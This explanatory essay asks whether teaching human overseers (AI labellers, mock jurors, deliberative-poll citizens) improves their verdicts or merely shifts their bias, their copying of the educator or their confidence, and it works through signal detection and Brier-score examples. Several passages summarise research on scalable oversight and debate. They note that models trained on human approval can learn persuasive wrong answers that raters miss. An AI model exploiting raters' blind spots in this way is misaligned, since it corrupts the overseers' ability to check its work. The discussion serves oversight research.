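# Does Educating Human Overseers Change Their Verdicts or Only Their Confidence?

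## Who are the overseers, and what might teaching them change?

Many decisions rest on the judgment of people who are not experts in what they judge. Jurors decide whether an accused person is guilty, citizens at a public consultation decide whether they favour a policy, and paid labellers decide whether an AI system's answers are good. Courts, governments and AI companies often teach these people first, hoping they will judge better. But teaching can change a judgment in several ways, not all of them improvements.

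An overseer might be a labeller with no medical training who rates a chatbot's medical answers for the company that built it. Before she starts, she reads a two-page lesson on which symptoms after a knock to the head call for a hospital scan, written by a doctor the company hired. She then reads fifty of the chatbot's answers to patients, marks each one accurate or inaccurate, and states how sure she is. The lesson is good except for one mistake. The doctor wrote that a patient who never lost consciousness and feels well can stay at home, but forgot the exception for people on blood-thinning drugs, who may need a scan anyway.

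The labeller is an *overseer*, someone whose judgment of a case, a policy or an AI output other people rely on when they decide what happens next. Her *verdict* is that judgment, which here is "accurate" or "inaccurate" but could be "guilty" in a courtroom or "in favour" in a poll. Her *confidence* is how likely she thinks it is that her verdict is right. *Education* is any information, instruction, training or discussion that overseers receive to help them judge better. The *educator* is whoever chooses or supplies it, which here is the doctor but elsewhere could be a judge, the writers of a briefing booklet or an AI system. *Ground truth* is the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score verdicts, though the people who supply it can be wrong too.

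Four things may follow from the lesson.

- The labeller's verdicts become more correct. She used to accept an answer that told a man who kept vomiting after a fall to sleep it off, and now she marks it inaccurate.
- Her verdicts become more like those of other labellers. They all used to guess, each in their own way, and now they all apply the same two pages.
- Her verdicts move closer to the doctor's, mistakes included. When the chatbot rightly sends a patient on blood thinners for a scan, she marks the answer inaccurate, though a week earlier she would have let it pass.
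- Her verdicts stay the same and she holds them more firmly. She says that she is 90 per cent sure where she used to say 60.

Several of these outcomes can occur together. The labeller may well improve on most of the fifty answers, copy the doctor's mistake on two or three, agree more with her colleagues on nearly all of them, and feel surer even about concussion in small children, which the lesson never mentioned. The company can easily see agreement and confidence, but not correctness. Labellers will agree with one another whether they have all learned the right answer or all picked up the same mistake. If the company checks their work against the doctor's own ratings, it will count the blood-thinner error as correct. Distinguishing these outcomes requires a separate score for each and some cases on which the educator is wrong.

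Researchers need to ask about confidence separately from verdicts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked participants to pick one of two statements and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, then showed them a debate between two AI systems and asked for both again. Without the confidence ratings, a participant who only became surer would seem unaffected by the debate.

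Training for labellers often concerns the task more than the subject. For *Med-EASi* (2023), a dataset of simplified medical texts, lay crowd-workers watched a video about the project, answered an exam question about the annotation format and worked through practice items, but were not taught medicine. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that new annotators typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90 per cent on exams with unfamiliar items. Passing such an exam shows that trainees have learned to agree with whoever wrote the answer key, which is evidence of correct judgement only to the extent that the key is right.

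### How developers use human ratings

The labeller's verdicts matter because developers train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose the better of two outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a model that imitates human feedback is useful because human feedback costs money, and that people compare pairs because absolute scores are inconsistent.

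In the usual version the reward model gives each output a score *r*, and it puts the probability that a person prefers output A to output B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73 per cent. Training uses the formula in reverse, inferring scores from labellers' preferences, so a lesson that changes those preferences can change the model. If 73 per cent of the newly taught labellers prefer the answer without the blood-thinner warning, the reward model learns to score that answer about a point higher, and the chatbot learns to drop the warning. The formula doesn't distinguish a preference that comes from medical knowledge from one that comes from something the doctor overlooked.

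*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust et al., 2026) lists other uses of human feedback besides reward models: methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, safety classifiers that learn from human labels to tell safe content from unsafe, and benchmarks that take human ratings as ground truth. It cites earlier work in which about a thousand well-chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. A handful of labellers could produce that many in a few weeks, and whatever they had learned from a single lesson would then affect the whole set.

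One obvious remedy is to give the job to experts, as developers already do, but experts can disagree. HealthBench, a dataset for evaluating medical AI, has physicians read a conversation and mark whether the AI's response meets a written criterion, for example about referring an emergency. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed more than 60,000 of these judgments and found disagreement in 22.5 per cent of cases. Jafari and colleagues gave three psychiatrists the same calibrated rubric for rating answers about mental health, and their agreement still fell well short of what researchers usually require. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different but coherent clinical philosophies, with one putting safety first and another focusing on keeping the patient engaged. The content of a lesson may therefore depend on which doctor a company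 hires to write it, and when doctors differ, it is not always clear that either has made a mistake.

### When the model knows more than the rater

Lay readers can judge some qualities of a medical answer without help. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), ten laypeople rated how actionable, understandable and trustworthy AI answers to patients' questions were, while five physicians rated accuracy, completeness and potential harm. This division seems sensible, but it also shows the danger of training a model on lay approval alone, which teaches it to give clear answers that seem trustworthy, whether or not they are right.

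Experts run into the same limit later on. According to *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), even the best experts know one narrow field, while an advanced AI system may draw on several at once. Checking an answer about medication for a pregnant patient with kidney disease could already take two or three specialists. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that people most want AI's help where expert judgment is scarce or unreliable, but they need expert judgment to know whether the help is any good.

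Training the model widens the gap because raters penalise only the errors they notice. The model learns to make fewer of those, while the errors raters miss go unpunished, or are rewarded if they make the answer more persuasive. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect the remaining mistakes to concentrate among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They conclude that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks that lack clear criteria and on which people are systematically wrong. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems solve expert-level problems yet fail in unintuitive ways, so familiarity with human error may not help reviewers much either.

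Researchers call the search for ways around this problem *scalable oversight*. Most proposals use AI to help humans judge, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. The older and simpler idea is to teach overseers what they don't know. But once the model knows more than anyone else available, it is also the most convenient teacher, and overseers end up learning from the system they have to check.

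### The 2019 case for experiments on judges

The proposal to study human judges of AI by experiment goes back at least to Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They started from the plan of asking people many questions about what they want and training AI on the answers. If people answered reliably, the only uncertainties left would concern machine learning, but Irving and Askell gave four reasons why people do not. People have biases. They also lack knowledge, and deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, may require knowing both medicine and law. Some questions take more thinking than a person can do, and the right answer to some depends on the customs of a particular community. Only experiments with people could settle how much damage these failings do.

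Irving and Askell mainly had debate in mind, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. They suspected that debate amplifies a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Strong judges, shown the best arguments on each side, could reach answers they would never have found alone, while dishonest debaters could exploit the prejudices of weak judges. There might be a threshold of ability between strong and weak judges, though Irving and Askell called this only an intuition and did not know which side of it most people fall on.

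"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) proposed using people as the debaters, because AI systems could not yet hold a real debate in ordinary language. In its prototype, two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lies about it. The judge sees only the rectangles they draw and, at the end, a single pixel from each. The paper also describes a debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science. The lay judge sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. This is an anecdote, but no amount of subject knowledge on the honest debater's side would have fixed that failure.

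Scoring the judges was a harder problem. Debate is meant for questions to which nobody has an independent answer, so nobody can check whether the judge got them right. Irving and Askell proposed starting with questions to which the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not, then moving towards complex and value-laden ones. They also listed "Can we train people to be better judges?" as an open question, with practice, debiasing and argument mapping among the possible methods. They had some reason for hope, since research on forecasting suggested that brief training in probability helps amateurs predict world events. They listed separately the question of whether skill in judging one subject carries over to another. If it does not, a lesson on head injuries would be of little use to a company.

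In a post announcing the paper, Irving and Askell wrote that they were starting this research at OpenAI and hiring social scientists to do it. Experimenters no longer need people to stand in for AI debaters; Carro and colleagues, for example, showed their participants debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Recchia and colleagues trace the idea behind "sandwiching" tests to the 2019 paper. In these tests, non-experts work with a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know the answers score the result. Irving also co-authored the 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so his doubts about plain human approval have, if anything, grown.

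### Three kinds of study and their standards of correctness

In a *deliberative poll*, organisers survey a random sample of citizens about a policy and give them briefing materials meant to be balanced. The participants spend a day or more discussing the issue in moderated small groups and questioning experts, then answer the same survey again. Most of the questions have no agreed right answer, so if a third of the participants change their minds about the pension age, that alone doesn't show that they judge the matter better than before. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised topics for this reason. Organisers can test whether participants have learned facts about pensions, but such a test doesn't assess their verdicts on the policy.

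A *jury instruction* is what a judge tells jurors about the law and, in some courts, about how to weigh a type of evidence, such as an eyewitness's identification of a suspect. To test an instruction, experimenters present a fictional trial to mock jurors, give the instruction to some of them, and vary the quality of the evidence. For example, the witness might have watched the robber for a minute in daylight or for three seconds at night. There is no true answer to whether the fictional defendant is guilty, but the experimenters know how good the evidence is because they set it. Jurors who have learned something useful should convict more readily on the good identification than on the poor one.

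In an *AI-assisted labelling experiment*, people judge AI outputs with and without an AI system's help, and experimenters compare their verdicts with known answers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. Some worked alone. Others saw part of an AI fact-checker's output, which could be its search results, quotations from web pages, its reasoning, its verdict, its stated confidence or two opposing cases side by side. All of this is education in the broad sense, with the fact-checker as the educator. Each of the 1,918 sentences has a "golden" label from high-quality human raters, so the experimenters can score every verdict and look separately at the sentences the fact-checker got wrong.

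Some known answers are less certain than others. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) distinguishes objective features, which a program or one careful annotator can determine, from subjective ones such as harmfulness or tone, which need several raters because raters often disagree. Factual accuracy is closer to objective, but people still had to produce the golden labels. Jain and colleagues expect such labels to become harder to collect as AI improves, and they suspect there may already be no good way to collect them for some domains, such as moral reasoning.

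## How can a better verdict be told from a shifted, copied or merely surer one?

Suppose the company gives its labeller a mix of 100 chatbot answers it knows are good and 100 it knows are bad, and asks her to flag the bad ones. Before the lesson she flags 60 of the bad answers and 40 of the good ones, so she is right 60 per cent of the time. After the lesson she catches more of the bad ones, but that alone doesn't show whether she has learned to recognise them or now flags more answers of both kinds.

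### Sensitivity and criterion

To tell these apart, researchers need two rates. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of bad answers she flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of good answers she flags. Hers start at 0.60 and 0.40. With signal detection theory, researchers can use these rates to calculate how well she tells bad answers from good and, separately, how readily she flags answers. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI outputs for mistakes and unfairness.

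The theory assumes that each answer looks suspicious to her to some degree. Bad answers look more suspicious on average, but some look fine and some good answers look odd. A graph of her impressions would show two overlapping bell curves, with the one for bad answers further to the right. She flags every answer to the right of a certain point. Nobody can observe the curves or the point directly, but H and F are enough to estimate them.

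The calculation uses a function called z, which converts a share into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of a curve's width.) A share of 50 per cent gives z = 0, 84 per cent gives about 1, and 98 per cent gives about 2. Shares below half give negative values, so 16 per cent gives about −1. Sensitivity, d′, and criterion, c, are then

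d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

To see why, put the middle of the good curve at 0 and that of the bad curve at d′, and let k be the point beyond which she flags. The shares of good and bad answers beyond k are F and H, so z(F) = −k and z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) leaves d′, the distance between the curves. The formula for c gives k − d′/2, which is how far her flagging point lies from the midpoint between the curves. A d′ of 0 means that she cannot tell bad answers from good. A negative c means that she flags readily, and a positive c means that she is reluctant to flag. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) points out that some authors drop the minus sign from the formula for c, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values.

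Before the lesson, the labeller's d′ is about 0.51 and her c is 0. If the lesson teaches her to recognise bad answers, H might rise to 0.75 and F fall to 0.25, which raises her d′ to about 1.35 and leaves c at 0. If the lesson only makes her suspicious, H might rise to 0.80 and F to 0.63. She then catches more bad answers than if she had learned to recognise them, but her d′ is still about 0.51. Her c falls to about −0.59 and her accuracy to 58.5 per cent.

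*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a real improvement. In the study, 32 US intelligence analysts took a 30-minute lesson on flaws that reveal AI-generated images, such as malformed hands and waxy skin. Each analyst judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 different ones after it, and two groups saw the sets in opposite orders. Their d′, which measures how well they told real images from AI-generated ones, rose by 0.36. Their c, which measures bias towards one answer, moved by −0.12, slightly towards answering "AI-generated", but a shift that small could easily be chance.

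The paper's headline gain of 9 percentage points in accuracy is less secure because it comes from subtracting one group's gain from the other's. If the lesson helped both groups equally, that subtraction cancels its effect and leaves only the difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. The published coefficients imply that one group gained about 1 point and the other about 10, an average of 5 to 6. No group judged both sets without a lesson in between, so part of that average gain may have come from practice.

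A change of criterion is easier to miss. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some participants also saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. They were more willing than people working alone to say that the theme was present, but neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who could explore the evidence with the AI's help, but saw no recommendation, had roughly the same criterion as people working alone. Participants who knew more about the task tended to have a higher d′, but their knowledge did not protect them against the shift in criterion.

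### How the choice of test cases can flatter a lesson

Accuracy depends on both sensitivity and criterion. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, imagines two people taking a memory test for faces, half of which they have seen before. One scores 84 per cent and the other 74, yet both have the same sensitivity, a d′ of 2.0. The second person recognises faces just as well but says "seen before" too readily, getting 98 per cent of the old faces right but only half of the new ones.

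The mix of cases in the test can distort accuracy even more. When half the answers are bad, the suspicious labeller's accuracy falls slightly, from 60 to 58.5 per cent. If the test contained six bad answers for every good one, the same change in her behaviour would raise it from 60 to about 74 per cent. That is almost as high as it would be if she had really improved, even though she is no better at telling good answers from bad.

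This problem arose in research on fake news. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn the tricks people use to spread misinformation, so that they can recognise them later. In an early experiment, players rated false tweets as less reliable after the game, but the experiment used 18 false tweets and only 3 true ones. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of students repeated the experiment with 24 false tweets and 8 true ones. Belief in the false tweets fell again, by 0.58 standard deviations across the four teams, but belief in the true ones fell by 0.51. A further analysis found that the results were about eight times more likely if the game had no effect on players' ability to tell true from false than if it had one. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) had already reached the same conclusion in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do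 Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, by reanalysing five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game.

Supporters of the games replied with a much larger reanalysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). It pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, moved some way back towards believing that the training works, but noted that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' own extended research group. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as fake stories with unrealistically obvious signs of fakery, pooling them would not remove it. A high d′ on such stories would be weak evidence that people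 can tell true from false in the news they actually read. Similarly, a labeller's high score on a test of blatant errors would be weak evidence that she can judge subtle ones.

### When d′ and c mislead

Both formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, and yes-or-no verdicts cannot show whether they are. Bad answers may well vary more than good ones, since some contain glaring mistakes and others a single wrong dose. Suppose the curve for good answers has a standard deviation of 1, while the curve for bad answers has a standard deviation of 1.5 and is centred 1 unit further to the right. A labeller who flags 63 per cent of the bad answers and 31 per cent of the good ones has a d′ of 0.83. If she starts to require stronger evidence before flagging an answer, and so flags only 37 per cent of the bad and 6.7 per cent of the good, her d′ rises to 1.17, although her knowledge has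 not changed.

The usual remedy is to ask labellers to rate their suspicion, say from 1 to 6. Researchers treat each step on the scale as a possible threshold for flagging, calculate H and F at each one, and plot the pairs as a curve. The area under it, the *ROC area*, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If the bell curves are equally wide after all, the labeller's ROC area starts at about 0.64, rises to 0.83 if she gets better at telling bad answers from good ones, and stays at 0.64 if she only becomes more suspicious. In another paper, Higham and his co-authors show that comparing the average ratings of good and bad items instead can suggest better discrimination where there is none.

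Experimenters can also show an overseer one good and one bad answer side by side and ask which is bad. She then has no threshold for flagging answers that could shift, so the percentage she gets right is a fair measure of sensitivity, as long as she doesn't favour one side of the screen.

On a short test, a labeller may flag all 25 bad answers. The hit rate is then 1, for which z is infinite, so researchers commonly replace 25 out of 25 with 24.5 out of 25, which gives 0.98. This correction is reasonable when a few people need it, but Wixted argues that when many do, the problem is the test, which may be too easy or have too few items.

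Modirrousta-Galian and Higham caution that a change in criterion, the measure of bias, need not mean that people have moved their threshold. For example, a frightening lesson on head injuries may make every answer look worse to a labeller without changing her standard.

A lower threshold can also be useful. The suspicious labeller misses 20 fewer bad answers and raises 23 more false alarms. If a missed error costs the company more than about 1.15 times as much as a false alarm, she has become more useful, though a one-line instruction to flag more might have worked as well as the lesson. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that different thresholds partly explained why radiologists disagreed over the same X-rays. Radiologists were then told to read every image with a low threshold and reread the positive ones with a high threshold.

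### Confidence that outruns accuracy

The lesson might also change only how sure she is and leave all her flags the same. Suppose she used to say she was 65 per cent sure of each verdict and now says 85 per cent, while still getting 60 per cent right. Her H, F, d′ and c have not changed. Her *calibration*, the match between her stated confidence and the share of verdicts she gets right, has worsened from 5 points too sure to 25 points too sure.

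The *Brier score* measures this together with accuracy. For each verdict, take the stated probability that it is right, subtract 1 if it was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. Before the lesson, each right verdict costs her 0.35² = 0.1225 and each wrong one 0.65² = 0.4225:

0.60 × 0.1225 + 0.40 × 0.4225 = 0.2425

At 85 per cent confidence, each right verdict costs only 0.0225 but each wrong one costs 0.7225:

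0.60 × 0.0225 + 0.40 × 0.7225 = 0.3025

If she had said "50 per cent" every time, she would have scored 0.25. So after the lesson, her stated probabilities are worse than no information, although her flags are as good as before.

The Brier score splits into parts that show what went wrong. First restate her confidence as the probability that the answer is bad. At 65 per cent confidence, this is 0.65 for an answer she flags and 0.35 for one she passes. Then sort the answers into groups by that probability. The score equals

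calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

*Calibration error* is the average squared gap between the probability she gave a group of answers and the share of that group that was bad. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between the share of bad answers in each group and the share in the whole test, so it is large when her verdicts separate bad answers from good. *Uncertainty* depends only on the test, and is 0.25 when half the answers are bad.

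Sixty per cent of the answers she flags are bad, as are 40 per cent of those she passes. Both figures are 10 points from the overall 50 per cent, so her resolution is 0.1² = 0.01 before and after the lesson. Her calibration error rises from 0.05² = 0.0025 to 0.25² = 0.0625, which accounts for the whole change in her score.

Statistical correction can repair calibration after the fact, as Zhu and Ebert explain in their account of how to check forecasts, but it cannot improve resolution. If a company knows that its labeller is right 60 per cent of the time when she says she is 85 per cent sure, it can read her 85 as 60, but it cannot get knowledge from her that she doesn't have.

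The table gives the scores for each version of the lesson, assuming her confidence stays at 65 per cent unless the lesson changes it.

| | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0 | 65% | 0.2425 |
| Real improvement | 0.75 | 0.25 | 75% | 1.35 | 0 | 65% | 0.1975 |
| Mere suspicion | 0.80 | 0.63 | 58.5% | 0.51 | −0.59 | 65% | 0.2470 |
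| Confidence only | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.51 | 0 | 85% | 0.3025 |

The Brier score barely reflects the change in criterion, which is one reason to report d′ and c alongside it. It also doesn't show whether someone is overconfident or underconfident. The labeller who improved to 75 per cent would score 0.1975 whether she gave her confidence as 65 or 85 per cent, because both are 10 points out. Calibration on its own can also make someone look better than they are. Someone who answers "50 per cent" to everything on this test is perfectly calibrated but gives the company no information.

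The split also has practical limits. According to *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, researchers often have to round people's probabilities into groups before they can calculate the split, the estimates of its parts are biased, and it is hard to say whether a given difference between them is large.

All of this requires confidence stated as a probability, but many studies measure it more loosely. In *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015) drew the same distinction between suspicion and discrimination in trial verdicts, but they asked mock jurors to rate their confidence in six steps from "not at all confident" to "absolutely confident". Kamali and colleagues used a similar scale with five steps. Such ratings can show that one group is surer than another,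 but not that anyone is too sure, because nobody knows what share of verdicts a person should get right at step 4. A lesson may also change how people use the scale as well as how sure they feel. Recchia and colleagues avoided the difficulty by asking participants how probable each possible answer was, both before and after they talked with an AI system.

### Net and gross change

Researchers also want to know how many people's verdicts a lesson changed. Suppose 100 labellers judge the same answer, and 60 flag it before the lesson and 60 after. The *net change*, the shift in the average, is zero. But if 20 labellers withdrew their flags and 20 others added one, the *gross change*, the number of people who changed their verdict, is 40. To measure gross change, researchers have to follow the same people from one round to the next, because two separate samples show only the net change.

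Gross change can overstate the effect of a lesson because people do not answer consistently. If each labeller flagged the answer at random, with a 60 per cent chance each time, about 48 of the 100 would change their verdict between rounds even without a lesson. Net change can also occur without one. In the experiments by Graham and colleagues, participants who had only played Tetris between the two rounds still rated the tweets a little more sceptically the second time. Researchers therefore need to compare both figures with those for people who answer twice and learn nothing in between.

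Both figures can be used for policy questions because neither depends on a right answer, but they cannot show whether verdicts have improved. They also cannot show whether a group has come to agree more, which requires a measure of agreement.

### How to detect copying

A labeller who copies can score as well on every measure in the table as one who has learned to judge. Suppose the doctor who wrote the lesson rates the same 200 answers, and an independent panel of specialists supplies the ground truth. The doctor is right on 180 answers and wrong on 20. Of the 20 answers the doctor gets wrong, 10 are good and 10 are bad. One group of labellers takes the lesson, and another group does not and gets 60 per cent right on every set of answers it is tested on.

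Taught labellers might learn nothing about judging answers but give the doctor's verdict half the time and their own old verdict otherwise. They would then score 80 per cent where the doctor is right, the average of the doctor's 100 and their old 60, and 30 per cent where the doctor is wrong, the average of 0 and 60.

| | Doctor right (180 answers) | Doctor wrong (20 answers) | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
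| Untaught | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Taught, and judging better | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Taught, and copying half the time | 80% | 30% | 75% |

The last two groups have the same overall accuracy, hit rate (0.75), false-alarm rate (0.25) and d′ (1.35). They differ only in the column for the doctor's mistakes.

Overall accuracy conceals copying because copying pays whenever the educator is better than the learner. If learners are right a share *a* of the time, the educator is right a share *q* of the time, and the learners copy a share *s* of verdicts regardless of whether the educator is right, their accuracy changes by

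s × (q − a)

Here that is 0.5 × (0.90 − 0.60), or 15 percentage points. Labellers who copied everything would score even higher, at 90 per cent, but the company could get the same result by using the doctor's ratings directly, without paying labellers. Recchia and colleagues therefore argue that a method for overseeing an AI system should have to beat simply deferring to that system.

A person with a model's help can outscore the model without getting better at catching its errors. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people talking with a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. They suggest that some of the gain on factual questions could come from people answering what they know and deferring to the model on the rest. For example, a person who knows 20 per cent of the answers to a set of two-way questions and guesses the others scores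 60 per cent alone. If the model is right 75 per cent of the time, on the questions she knows as often as on the others, this strategy raises her score to 80 per cent. But on the questions the model gets wrong, her score falls from 60 per cent alone to 20 per cent with its help, because she can catch its errors only where she already knows the answer.

The untaught group is essential because educators tend to go wrong on hard cases, where untaught labellers may also score poorly. Taught labellers might score 30 per cent where the doctor is wrong, but this is weak evidence of copying if untaught labellers score 35 per cent on the same answers. The evidence of copying is the drop from the untaught score to the taught score, which is 30 points in the second table.

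The drop still doesn't show how a labeller picked up the doctor's error. She may have trusted the doctor over her own judgement, or she may have carefully applied a written rule without ever learning that it had an exception. Learning and copying can also offset each other. If the lesson helps her recognise some of the doctor's mistakes but leads her to adopt others, her score on those 20 answers may not change.

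Twenty answers are also very few, though the number a study needs depends on its design. Experimenters can get more wrong cases by making the educator err more often. Recchia and colleagues note that in some earlier experiments on AI oversight, the AI adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. But this design doesn't reproduce the situation in which an overseer has most reason to defer, which is when she knows that the AI is usually right.

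## Do citizens who learn about an issue change their views because of what they learned?

Organisers of deliberative polls usually find that participants learn facts about an issue and change their views on it. It is much harder to show that participants changed their views because of the facts rather than the people they met or the arguments they heard.

### The Manchester poll on crime

The first deliberative poll, held in Manchester in April 1994, was about what Britain should do about crime. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002), in *Considered Opinions*, report that interviewers questioned 869 randomly chosen voters and invited them to a weekend of discussion, offering a hotel room, £50 and the prospect of appearing on television. The 301 who came were much like the rest in age, class and opinions, but on five of eight factual questions they were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to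 know the answer.

The organisers sent participants a booklet that set out the main proposals and the arguments for and against them. In Manchester, participants spent five and a half hours in small groups with trained moderators, three hours questioning experts and two hours questioning MPs from the three main parties. Then they filled in the same questionnaire as before.

By the end, participants were less keen on punishment. Average support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a scale of 1 to 5. On 35 of 52 questions about policies and the beliefs behind them, the average answer shifted too much to put down to chance. Average support for the death penalty hardly changed, even though 42 per cent of participants gave a different answer the second time.

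Their share of correct answers to four questions about law and punishment also rose, from 53.3 to 71.4 per cent. Nearly all of this gain came from two facts. Half the participants knew at the start that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe, and 80 per cent knew it at the end. The share who knew that Britain had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20 to 58 per cent. On three questions about politics in general, such as the number of MPs, scores fell slightly. Across all seven questions, correct answers rose from 52.0 to 61.7 per cent.

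To find out who had moved, Luskin and colleagues combined most of the policy questions into five indices running from 0 to 1 and used regression, a method that estimates how much of a difference goes with one factor while holding others constant. Their equation was

P₂ − P₁ = a + b × I₂ + d × (P₁ − G₁)

Here P₁ and P₂ are a participant's positions before and after, I₂ is the share of the seven facts she got right at the end, and G₁ is the average starting position of the others in her small group. So b is how much further people who got all seven facts right moved than people who got none right, and d is how strongly people moved towards their group.

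| Policy index | Before | After | Change | Extra change with full marks (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter punishment | 0.597 | 0.537 | −0.059 | −0.075 |
| Tackling social causes of crime | 0.787 | 0.835 | +0.048 | −0.007 |
| More police and police powers | 0.648 | 0.586 | −0.062 | −0.100 |
| Fewer protections for suspects | 0.445 | 0.406 | −0.039 | −0.077 |
| More self-protection by citizens | 0.696 | 0.662 | −0.034 | −0.066 |

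On every index except social causes, people with full marks moved further in the same direction as the whole sample than people with no marks did, by 7 to 10 per cent of the scale (Luskin and colleagues put it at 8 to 10). On punishment, someone who knew six of the facts would have moved only about 4 per cent of the scale further than someone who knew two. Knowledge and the small group together explain less than 8 per cent of the variation in how far people moved on the punishment index.

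### Did the best informed learn the most?

Luskin and colleagues rejected the obvious measure of learning, the rise in a person's score (I₂ − I₁), because a test of seven easy questions has a low ceiling. A participant who already knows six or seven of the answers can show almost no gain, however much she learns that the test doesn't cover. Psychologists have also found that people who know a lot about a subject take in new information about it more easily, so the people who learned the most could show the smallest gains. Under these assumptions, a person's final score tracks her true learning better than her measured gain does.

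The argument about the ceiling is sound, but people with high final scores may also have been different from the start. Suppose one participant knew six of the facts both before and after, while another went from two to five. The first participant gained nothing but has the higher final score.

In a footnote, Luskin and colleagues report getting essentially the same results when they replaced final knowledge with the knowledge people had before the weekend. They say they kept final knowledge partly for rhetorical reasons. The check shows that the problem is serious, because the weekend cannot have caused what people knew before it. People who already knew more were more likely to change their views in the same direction as the rest of the sample. Perhaps they learned more, as the researchers assume, or perhaps they found the arguments easier to follow or filled in the questionnaire more carefully.

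The choice of questions adds to the doubt, because the knowledge index includes general political facts on which scores did not rise over the weekend. According to another footnote, they were included because the index works better with them. Knowing the number of MPs may identify a well-informed person, but it is poor evidence of what she learned in Manchester. However, education did not predict movement on any of the five indices, so knowledge is probably not just a stand-in for schooling.

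Luskin and Fishkin, in *Deliberation and Learning*, say that the pattern is frequent in later polls, where the people who know the most at the end account for a disproportionate share of the average shift. Repetition makes a fluke unlikely, but it doesn't remove the doubt, because the finding is again based on how much people knew at the end rather than how much they learned.

### The pull of the small group

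Much of the small group's apparent effect, which was far larger than that of knowledge, is a statistical artefact. The estimate of d averaged −0.38, so a participant who started at one end of the scale in a group at the other end would have moved 38 per cent of the scale further than someone who started at her group's average. No participant was that far from her group. The artefact arises because P₁ appears on both sides of the equation. Anyone who happens to tick an extreme answer the first time will probably tick a milder one the second time, which looks like moving towards the group even if she never listened to it.

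When Luskin and colleagues entered the person's position and the group's position separately, the estimate for the group averaged 0.21 and was statistically significant on only two of the five indices. The groups' averages were also close together. Moving a participant from the group with the lowest average to the one with the highest would have shifted her position by about 4 per cent of the scale.

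They concluded that opinion change depended very modestly on the group and rather more on learning, but the comparison favours learning. It covers the whole possible range of knowledge, from no facts to all seven, but only the range of group averages that occurred. The group estimate is also better evidence of cause, because organisers of deliberative polls assign people to small groups at random. Knowledge was not assigned, so its link with opinion change may reflect other differences between participants.

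### A random order in New Haven

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, came closer to isolating a cause by building a randomised experiment into a deliberative poll. In March 2002, 133 of the 1,032 people originally interviewed met in the New Haven, Connecticut, area to discuss whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses. The researchers randomly assigned eight small groups to discuss the airport first and eight to discuss revenue sharing first. Participants answered the questions by telephone beforehand, on paper after the first session, and again at the end.

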